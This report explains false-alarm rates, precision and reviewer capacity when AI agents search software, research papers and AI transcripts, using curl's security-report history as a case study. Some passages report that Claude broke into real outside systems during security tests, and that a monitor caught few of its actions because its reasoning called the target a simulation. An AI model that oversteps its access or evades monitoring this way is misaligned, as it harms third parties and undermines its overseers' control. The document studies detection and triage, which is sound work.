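# Controlling false alarms when AI agents search exhaustively for anomalies and contradictions

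## What an exhaustive AI search does and how its errors are counted

In an exhaustive AI search, AI agents read every item in a collection and report whatever looks wrong. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task with little supervision, opening files, running code and writing up the results. The collection may be a program's source code, several years of research papers, a stack of application forms or the logs of other AI systems. People have long checked such collections mostly by sampling them or looking where they expected trouble, because reading everything would have cost too much.

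Agents also report problems that do not exist. Each of these false alarms takes up a reviewer's time, because someone has to investigate the report to find out that it is false. A search that finds many real problems can still take more reviewing effort than it is worth if false alarms greatly outnumber them.

### What the searches look for

The best-documented use of exhaustive AI search is finding security flaws in software. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source projects and publishes a running count, which stood at 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November 2026. Other searches go through documents. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers, looking only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public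 Funding Applications* (2025) describes about 7,000 automated checks on the fields of 200 applications.

AI developers also search their own models' records. After learning that Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts (step-by-step logs of what a model did) for similar cases.

The faults are of two kinds. An anomaly is one item that departs from what is normal or required, such as a large electricity bill for a flat that stood empty all month. To judge the bill, a reader has to know how much electricity an empty flat normally uses. A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true, such as a lease that gives the deposit as £900 on page 2 and £1,200 on page 9. A reader can spot the mismatch without an outside standard, but cannot tell from the two pages alone which figure is right. If page 9 is a later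 amendment, both figures can stand and the reported contradiction is a false alarm.

Contradictions in research papers can be just as plain. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers on papers with planted contradictions. One edit changed a 2.25× speed-up near the start of a paper to 2.5× but left the original figure in the results. Another edit reversed a statement about keeping training and test data apart, while the section describing the separate sets stayed the same. Searching for contradictions takes more checks than searching for odd items, because 1,000 statements make 499,500 possible pairs.

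### From the search to the reviewer

Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how a security team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, uses many AI agents to examine the code that the network depends on. One agent studies part of the code and writes specific hypotheses, each stating where the program starts to assume a field is valid, what property should hold, and how it might break. Another agent takes one hypothesis, traces the code, and tries to build a reproducer, which is a self-contained test that makes the failure happen again. Anything the search flags is called a candidate until it is checked.

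The team requires its agents to record, for each candidate, the point an attacker can reach, the property that should hold, how it breaks, and observable proof such as a crash. A remark that some code looks risky does not qualify. A separate validation step re-checks every candidate and removes duplicates, and both the accepted and rejected candidates guide the next round of hypotheses. Candidates that survive become findings, and a person decides whether each one is real, whether the team already knew of it, and whether to disclose it. According to Baxevanis, most candidates are rejected before that review because they are wrong, duplicate or out of scope.

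Searches differ mainly in how they filter candidates before a person reviews them. The filter may be a verifier, a program or second agent that tests each candidate. Bianchi and colleagues used a second GPT-5 pass to double-check every mistake from the first pass and remove those it judged false. When candidates come with a numerical measure of evidence, a statistical rule can keep only those above a threshold chosen to limit the share of false alarms.

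A filter that uses little compute can also select which records a more compute-intensive model reads. In Anthropic's scan, a first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed all 9.2 million. The scan found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as severe.

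No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts, and this is the real change of the last two years. Reading has become cheap. Deciding whether a report is right still takes a person who knows the code or the subject, and there are about as many of those as before. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, writes as a former head of security for the Go programming language that the bottleneck is no longer finding possible flaws but working out which ones are real. Anthropic came to much the same view in May 2026, when it named human capacity to triage, report and patch as the limit on fixing what its models find. (Triage is the work of deciding which reports are real, which matter and which to handle first.)

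Figures from review queues support these claims. Elastic, a software company that pays outsiders for reports of flaws in its products, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 (17%) of the 37,966 candidates on Anthropic's tally. People review a far smaller share of flagged model logs. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's reports that automated monitors on its most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them, after software has filtered and summarised the rest.

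### Counting the errors

Every item in a search either has a real problem or does not, and the search either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 expense claims, of which 100 contain a real error. It flags 80 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900.

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 (false alarms) | 179 |
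| Not flagged | 20 (missed) | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The basic error measures are all ratios of numbers in this table.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that have a real problem | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of real problems that the search flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | share of sound items that the search wrongly flags | 99 / 9,900 = 1% |
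| Precision | share of flagged items that are real problems | 80 / 179 = 45% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, 55% of the flags in this example are false. The 1% is a share of the 9,900 sound claims, most of which no reviewer will see, while the 55% is a share of the 179 claims flagged for review. Sound claims outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so flagging just 1% of them produces 99 false flags, more than the 80 correct ones.

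The same is true of medical tests. *Disease Prevalence Matters* gives figures for a rapid COVID-19 antigen test that wrongly returns a positive result for 0.9% of uninfected people. If 1% of the people tested are infected, only 43.7% of the positive results are correct, and if 0.1% are infected, only 7.1% are.

A search with high sensitivity can still produce mostly false alarms. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through data on 2,162 men who had biopsies for suspected prostate cancer. A measure based on a blood test flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, so its precision was 26%. When the original researchers nearly doubled the cutoff, the false-alarm rate fell from 84% to 43%, but sensitivity also fell, to 72%. Telling an agent to report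 only what it is sure of likewise reduces false alarms at the expense of missing more real anomalies, and the person giving the instruction usually doesn't know the size of either effect.

Terms vary between fields and sometimes conflict, so plain words such as "false alarm" and "missed error" are safer. Doctors call precision "positive predictive value" and report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, instead of the rate itself. A "false positive" is normally a false alarm, but *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* uses the term for an error that the system missed, and "false negative" for a false alarm.

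The false discovery rate (FDR) needs a little more care, because it describes a procedure and not a single batch of results. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, start from the null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that nothing is wrong with a given item. To report an item is to reject that assumption. If a search reports V items that are in fact sound and S items with real problems, the false share of its reports is V / (V + S). In the expense example, if all 179 flags go straight to the reviewer, that is 99 / 179, or 55%. The FDR is the expected value of this share, roughly the average over many repetitions of the same search:

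FDR = E[V / (V + S)], with the share counted as 0 when V + S = 0.

A search with an FDR of 10% can therefore produce a batch in which 30% of the reports are false, as long as the average across batches is 10%.

Benjamini and Hochberg count the share of false reports as zero when a search reports nothing. Without this rule, no method could control the FDR for a collection with nothing wrong in it. Every report from such a collection is false, so the share is 1 whenever the search reports anything, and an average over only those searches would be 100%. With empty results counted as zero, the FDR for a clean collection equals the chance of reporting anything. A procedure that holds the FDR to 10% will therefore report nothing on such a collection at least nine times in ten.

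These figures also depend on the stage at which errors are counted. Suppose a verifier checks the 179 flagged claims and removes 90 of the 99 false alarms, but also mistakenly removes 8 of the 80 real errors. The reviewer then gets 81 findings, of which 72 are real. Precision is 45% for the candidates and 89% for the findings, while sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%.

In practice nobody has the whole table. Reviewers who look only at flagged items can fill in the top row, which is enough to calculate precision, but they can't calculate sensitivity or prevalence without knowing how many problems the search missed. Bianchi and colleagues estimated sensitivity by planting 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and their checker caught 60% of them. That is a fair estimate for the kinds of errors researchers think to plant, but it is less certain for errors they make without noticing.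 A search can also miss a problem because it never opened the file. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a fourth in a set of transcripts it had left out.

### What counts as a true finding

The agent's precision depends on what counts as a problem in the column headed "Real problem". Of its 179 flags, 80 were on faulty expense claims, which gives a precision of 45%. If the accounts office already knew about 30 of those claims, counting only the 50 new ones gives 28%. If 35 of the 50 are rounding differences of a few pence, only 15 are correct, new and worth someone's time, which gives 8%. If the office fixes 10 of those 15, counting only the fixed claims gives 6%.

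Published figures differ in this way. The outside firms that review candidates for Anthropic confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had looked at, or 94.2%. "Confirmed" means that the flaw exists. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the rate includes duplicates and flaws that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also prioritizes more severe flaws, so the rate may not hold for unreviewed candidates.

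It can take months to establish whether a finding is new. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered several of its totals, largely because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. Judgments of a flaw's severity also vary, and the dashboard lists separate ratings from Claude, the reviewing firm and the maintainer. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them, about 12%. The number patched will grow, since patches take time. The 12% cannot be compared directly with the 94.2%, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without the firms' independent check.

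The study of AI papers shows most clearly that a reported mistake can be real but unimportant. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 reported mistakes by hand and found that 263 were real, a precision of 83.2%. They judged only 86 of those to be substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result or mislead a typical reader. For example, one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it holds about 0.3 million. Many of the others were slips such as a reference to the wrong equation. If only substantive mistakes count, precision is 27%, which is probably an overestimate because the sample came only from papers in which the checker had already flagged something potentially substantive.

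A harsher test for security flaws is whether attackers ever use them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026, and CyberScoop reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The other 1,047 may still matter, because some may be exploited later, and a flaw that a maintainer fixes in time may never show up in the attack statistics.

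## How more searching changes the share of true findings

In the earlier example, 1% of the expense claims contained an error, and 45% of the agent's flags were correct. Problems are far rarer in many of the collections that agents now search. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, for example, found four serious incidents. When problems are that rare, a search needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, or nearly all of its flags will be wrong.

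### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a company searches 1,000,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work, and 100 of them contain a real violation, such as an agent using a password without permission. The search has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it flags 90 of the 100 transcripts with violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 without. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged transcripts contain a real violation, a precision of about 0.9%. If a person needs 30 minutes to judge each flagged transcript, reviewing them all takes about 5,000 hours, or about 56 hours for each real violation found.

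The same steps give a general formula. True candidates make up a share of all items equal to prevalence × sensitivity. False candidates make up a share equal to (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate. Precision is the true share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Odds make the arithmetic simpler. Before the search, the odds that a given transcript contains a violation are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Dividing sensitivity by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the search is to flag a faulty item than a sound one. The odds after a flag are then a single product:

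odds that a flagged item is real = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999, or about 1:111. The flag is strong evidence, but the finding is still unlikely to be real because the prior odds were so low.

A precision of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which would require a likelihood ratio of 9,999. Better sensitivity can't raise the ratio that far, since catching all 100 violations would raise it only from 90 to 100, and precision to about 1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in every 11,000 sound transcripts.

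| False-alarm rate | True candidates | False candidates | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5,045 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 545 |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90 |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 50 |

*StepShield* (2026) tested ways to catch AI agents that break their rules. Its best detector, a language model that reads the agents' logs, caught 95.4% of the logs that showed a rogue agent and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. Rogue agents appeared in 8.1% of the test logs, so about 60% of the alerts were correct. On the company's million transcripts, where problems are much rarer, the same detector would flag about 56,000 sound transcripts, and fewer than 1 in 500 of its alerts would be correct.

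The monitors that AI companies run on their own agents flag much less. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so their false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.2%. That is well below the 1% in the example, but even 0.1% would be eleven times too high for 50% precision at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs went on to further review. That is 10 to 100 per million, few enough for people to read, but the figure doesn't show how many violations the monitors missed.

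A precision figure from a test therefore applies only at the test's own prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier, which showed that summaries based on precision change with prevalence, while curves plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate do not. *HALLMARK* (2026) applies this to AI tools that check whether a paper's references are genuine. If 2% of references are bad, only 4.0% of the references that GPT-5.1 flags are bad, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad references, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged many good ones. A test can still rank the tools, because the tool with the highest likelihood ratio has the highest precision at any prevalence.

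### From intrusion detection to bug-hunting agents

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought the argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000.

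Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

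When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, but those that looked for anything unusual mostly did not, which is discouraging for open-ended searches. Axelsson assumed the prevalence rather than measuring it, but the conclusion holds even if that figure changes a lot. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins.

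Later work looked at how to respond when most alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, which Dolan-Gavitt presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, applies the argument to AI agents that hunt for software flaws. Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, which builds such agents, and used the same illustration as Axelsson. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of being ill. Software flaws are rare too, so asking a language model whether a flaw is real leaves far too many false reports. XBOW instead requires its agents to supply evidence that ordinary code can test.

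XBOW also tried to raise prevalence before searching. It collected details of about 25 million repositories on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, and ranked them by how likely each was to be a realistic web application. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 flaws and had about 650 more waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest step to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

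### How a wider search adds false alarms

Searching twice as much material of the same kind doubles both the true and the false candidates, so precision stays the same and reviewing takes twice as long. Precision falls when problems are rarer in the new material than in the old. This is common because people tend to search the most likely places first.

Suppose 80 of the company's 100 violations are in 100,000 transcripts of security tests, and the other 20 are in 900,000 transcripts of routine work. The search has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate on both.

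| Transcripts searched | True candidates | False candidates | Precision | Review hours per true candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 security tests | 72 | 999 | 6.7% | 7 |
| 900,000 routine | 18 | 9,000 | 0.2% | 251 |
| All 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 56 |

Although the average is 56 hours, each violation from the routine transcripts takes about 34 times as much reviewing as one from the security tests. Anyone deciding whether to extend a search needs to know the precision of the extra candidates, which is usually lower than the average for the whole search.

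A much wider search can add few serious findings, as Anthropic's search for break-ins shows. After its first scan, Anthropic extended the search to non-security tests, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents, making it more than 3,000 times larger. The extension found nothing as serious as the four incidents already known, but it let the company say with more confidence that there were no others as serious.

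A search for contradictions compares pairs of statements, and n statements make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. So 10,000 statements make 49,995,000 pairs, and doubling the number of statements roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of real contradictions need not grow nearly as fast. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. If 3.3% of 10,000 statements formed separate contradictory pairs, there would be 165 real contradictions. Comparing every pair with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 500,000 false ones. For half of the reported contradictions to be real, a detector with 90% sensitivity would need a false-alarm rate of about 3 in a million.

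Practical systems therefore do not compare every pair. Semnani and colleagues built an agent that takes one fact at a time, retrieves passages likely to bear on it and looks for conflicts. People read an average of 21 passages for each fact they checked and found consistent. At that rate, 10,000 statements would need 210,000 comparisons instead of 50 million. The agent flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, a precision of 52%. The agent misses a contradiction if it does not retrieve the conflicting passage, which is one reason why 3.3% (23 of 700) is a minimum.

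Repeating a search also adds false alarms if the reviewer receives everything that any run flagged. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 20 independent runs would all pass a sound item 82% of the time (0.99^20), so together they would flag 18% of sound items. In the transcript example, that is about 182,000 false candidates. The 20 runs would almost certainly catch the ten violations that one run missed, but precision would fall to about 0.05%. False alarms also accumulate when a monitor judges each action in a long transcript separately. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action would flag nearly 10% of sound transcripts with 100 actions each, if the errors were independent.

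Repeated runs of a monitor are rarely independent. In one of the break-ins, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because Claude had described the target as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor misled by the text will probably make the same mistake each time it reads it. Repeated runs therefore add fewer false alarms than a calculation that assumes independence would predict, but they also find fewer of the missed problems.

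In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) measured the effects of repetition and wider scope on real code. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, containing a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times and made 28 false reports. At 8% per run, 20 independent runs would raise the chance of finding the flaw at least once to 81%. But a reviewer of all 100 runs would have had to read 36 reports for one known flaw.

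Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, with roughly 1 true report for every 50 false ones. Newer models are much stronger than o3, so these rates are out of date. The wider search also found a serious flaw that nobody had known about, which the ratio doesn't reflect. Dismissing 50 false reports at half an hour each would take 25 hours, and many security teams would accept that work to find a flaw that attackers could use over a network.

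### Using the extra computation to check

A company can use extra computing power to check the first search's findings instead of searching again. Suppose a second check of the transcripts has the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate, its errors are independent of the first search's, and people review only the candidates flagged both times. The likelihood ratios multiply to 90 × 90 = 8,100. About 81 true candidates and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, and the review takes about 90 hours instead of 5,000. However, the second check misses nine real violations that the first search found.

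The calculation depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If the second check repeated every mistake of the first, it would remove no false findings. It is more likely to remove them if it tests something different. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a language model read the logs of coding sessions and recorded each case in which the agent had failed the developer. One pass made systematic errors even though the instructions put precision first. The model recorded behaviour it judged to be bad when the developer had not objected, and it attributed failures to the agent that depended on files missing from the log. A second pass checked whether the evidence in each record supported the claim. People then checked 200 of the surviving records and estimated a precision of 93%.

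Automatic checking can also make repeated search practical. XBOW's agents attacked each Docker Hub package 100 times for each of several types of flaw. Ordinary code rejected the failed attempts with very little computation, though there were too many for any reviewer to read. More computation therefore lowers precision when it produces candidates that go to a person untested, but it can raise precision when it is used to test candidates first.

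### When further search stops paying

A simple model shows how far to extend a search. Let a be the computing cost of one extra candidate, r the cost of having a person review it, v the value of a true finding, and q the precision of the extra candidates. Each extra candidate costs a + r and is worth q × v on average, so further search pays as long as

q × v > a + r, or equivalently q > (a + r) / v.

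Suppose the transcript search costs one cent per transcript, or about $1 per candidate. A reviewer paid $50 an hour spends half an hour on each candidate, so r is $25. If the company values a confirmed violation at $5,000, precision must be at least 26 / 5,000, or 0.52%, for the search to break even. The full search has a precision of 0.9%. It costs about $262,000, including review, and finds violations worth $450,000. But precision is only 0.2% for the routine transcripts, which account for about $234,000 of the cost and $90,000 of the value. The company would do better to search only the security tests.

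Cheaper AI barely changes this answer. If computing were free, the required precision would fall only from 0.52% to 0.50%, because nearly all of the cost is the reviewer's time. The value of each finding matters much more. At $20,000 per violation, searching the routine transcripts would be worthwhile too. A precision that is far too low for spelling mistakes can therefore be acceptable for flaws that would let an attacker into a hospital's network.

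Economic models of flaw-hunting have begun to include these costs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of generating candidates from the costs of validating them and of handling accepted reports. In that model, a system that relies on superficial signs of a flaw can generate many more candidates without a matching rise in validated findings, so the total cost rises even though each candidate is cheap to generate. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) adds a similar cost to an earlier model of programs that pay outsiders to report flaws. The earlier model counted only successful discoveries and left out the flow of reports that a company had to read.

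The formula assumes the company can buy as many review hours as it wants. Often it can't, because few people know the code or the subject well enough. Suppose the company's reviewers can judge 500 candidates a week. If they receive only the candidates from the security tests, they confirm about 34 violations a week and finish in just over two weeks. If they receive all 10,089 candidates in random order, they confirm between four and five a week and need 20 weeks. The wider search eventually finds 18 more violations, but it delays confirmation of most of the other 72 by months.

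When capacity is fixed, each review gives up whatever else the reviewer could have found in that half hour, which may be worth far more than $25. Reviewing the most promising candidates first avoids much of this loss, provided the search gives some reliable basis for ranking them.

### A queue that fills faster than it empties

Reviewers can eventually clear the backlog from a single search, but a continuous search may produce candidates faster than they can review them. If 600 candidates arrive each week and reviewers handle 500, the backlog grows by 100 a week. After a year, 5,200 candidates are waiting, and a new one joining the end of the queue waits more than ten weeks. After two years the wait is about 21 weeks, and it keeps growing until fewer candidates arrive or reviewers handle more. Real problems wait as long as false ones, so a flaw may do its damage before anyone reads the report.

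Overload may also make the decisions worse. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this with the triage load L, which is arrivals divided by capacity. The quality of triage is 1 while L is at or below 1, and above that it is

quality = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1)),

where γ sets how sensitive the process is to overload. With γ = 1, the queue of 600 arrivals and 500 reviews has a quality of 0.83, and twice as many arrivals as reviews would bring it down to 0.5. As quality falls, serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. The shape of the curve is an assumption, so the numbers are only illustrative.

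The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, has had this kind of backlog for more than two years. Its staff "enrich" entries by adding severity scores and lists of affected products. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST (2026) said this was not enough. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher again.

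On 15 April 2026, NIST began prioritizing certain classes of entry in its National Vulnerability Database and labeling the rest lowest priority. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a computer scientist there, as saying that "our backlog keeps increasing too". The backlog would have grown even if every entry described a real flaw. False alarms lengthen such a backlog, but removing them all would not guarantee that it clears.

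Reordering the work helps the items that move forward. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) used records from large software projects to estimate the effect of always taking the most severe problems first. With no extra staff, critical items would spend 227 fewer days in the queue at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla, while less severe items would wait longer. Lending staff with the right expertise to other teams was less dependable. Across five organisations, it changed the share of critical work that teams could feasibly handle by between 0 and 85 percentage points, because some teams had no suitable colleagues with time to spare.

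## What AI searches of software and documents have found

People have checked the findings of AI searches in program code, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Precision, the share of findings they judged to be real problems, ranged from about 6% to 94%. Better AI explains some of that range, but much of it is due to differences in the material searched and in what the judges counted as a real problem. One of the clearest records comes from curl, a software project that has received reports from many AI tools and publishes its verdicts on them.

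### Fabricated reports at curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in up to 30 billion installations, in everything from phones and cars to game consoles. The project therefore puts security reports ahead of most other work.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk that Stenberg gave early that year about these reports. Stenberg estimated that about one in six used to describe a real security flaw. By the time of the talk, one in 20 or 30 did. Reporting a flaw used to take a lot of effort, which kept the number of bad reports down. Now anyone could ask a chatbot for a flaw in curl, tell it to make the flaw sound horrible, and send the result without checking it.

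One report from May 2025 described an attack using HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. It included a demonstration and fake output from a debugging tool, and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl. Stenberg still spent far too long on the report because it looked legitimate.

At the time, curl paid a bounty of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg suspected that reporters labelled every report critical because they wanted the money. The project asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It tried banning those who used AI, but they could open new accounts. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

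During the same period, curl's developers used AI tools on their own code and found more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. Someone who knew the code decided which of the tools' findings were real.

### More reports, and better ones

Fabricated reports then almost disappeared, while the total kept rising. Stenberg (2026, *High-Quality Chaos*) dates the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne, a website for submitting security reports, after a few weeks of taking them on GitHub. Reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all involved AI, and curl confirmed 15–16% as security flaws, slightly above the 2024 level. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

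Precision had returned to its level before the fabricated reports. But there were four to five times as many reports, which meant roughly four to five times as many real flaws to fix and a similar increase in reports that took time to read but turned out to be something else.

Closing the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement. Brockmeier notes that in early February Stenberg saw little sign that it had made a difference. AI models were also getting better during the same weeks. When Stenberg asked around informally, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. People who had noticed it were more likely to answer, but a change across so many projects suggests that better tools mattered more than anything curl did.

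Many of the unconfirmed reports describe what Stenberg calls "just a bug", meaning that the program misbehaves but an attacker gains nothing from it. These made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports on average during 2026, before a large batch arrived in November. If that average and the 15–16% confirmation rate cover roughly the same reports, about four in ten were neither a security flaw nor a bug. Very few of those were fabricated. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since spring, and that the typical AI report was accurate but much too long.

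Accurate reports still take a long time to judge. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) puts the time at hours to days per report, far more than the half hour in the earlier transcript example, and better reports take longer. The same slides quote a case from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and flagged 3,560 problems. At 30 minutes each, judging them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

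The curl project has fixed an unusually large number of flaws. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 188 published in the project's entire history up to May.

### Scans of the same code by different tools

Several AI companies have searched all of curl's code. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. In May 2026, someone with access ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project the results. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The AI had confirmed these itself by rechecking each candidate against the source code.

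*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's security team spent several hours on the five findings and confirmed one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Another was a bug but not a vulnerability. The other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already describes. One vulnerability in five findings is a precision of 20%, but the sample is too small to measure precision well. A search with a true precision anywhere between about 1% and 72% could plausibly have produced that result.

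Mythos was more accurate when it reported ordinary bugs. The same report described about twenty, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not noticeably better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more security flaws. But he also pointed out that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

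By 24 August Mythos could find nothing more in curl, and OpenAI's Codex Security tool also found nothing. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits, then submitted 29 reports, and within days curl had accepted six as low-severity flaws. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.) Fort, who works at AISLE, does not say what happened to the other 23. The title's comparison of six to zero overstates AISLE's advantage, because curl had already fixed the flaws that the other tools found earlier. Still, the six accepted reports show that curl's code had flaws even when the other tools found none.

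Three weeks later, on 15 September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS-Scanner service reported a much worse flaw. Curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which might let a hostile server run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely because it required, among other conditions, an upload of about the right size and a particular layout of memory. The project still rated the flaw high severity and brought its next release forward by two weeks. In May, Stenberg had noted that curl's last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023.

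That discovery persuaded curl to join OSS-Scanner, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, explains. On 5 November the service sent 45 findings that it classed as security flaws, each with a reproducer. It rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- Five (11%) were security flaws, all of low severity.
- 36 (80%) were just bugs.
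- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong. It got the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

The service had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a security flaw in only 11%. Stenberg described the reports as high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". The 11% figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity flaw.

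| Reports to curl | Security flaw | Just a bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI-written reports | about 17% | not given | not given |
| Early 2026 | 3–5% | not given | not given |
| From March 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| Mythos scan, May (5 findings) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OSS-Scanner, November (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The latest results look similar to November's. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight new reports and confirmed none as a security flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*. OSS-Scanner then sent another 25 findings, all of which it rated low. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* wrote that the team already had 19 confirmed flaws to announce with its next release and would not look at the new findings until after that. If findings stay this trivial, Stenberg may reconsider curl's participation.

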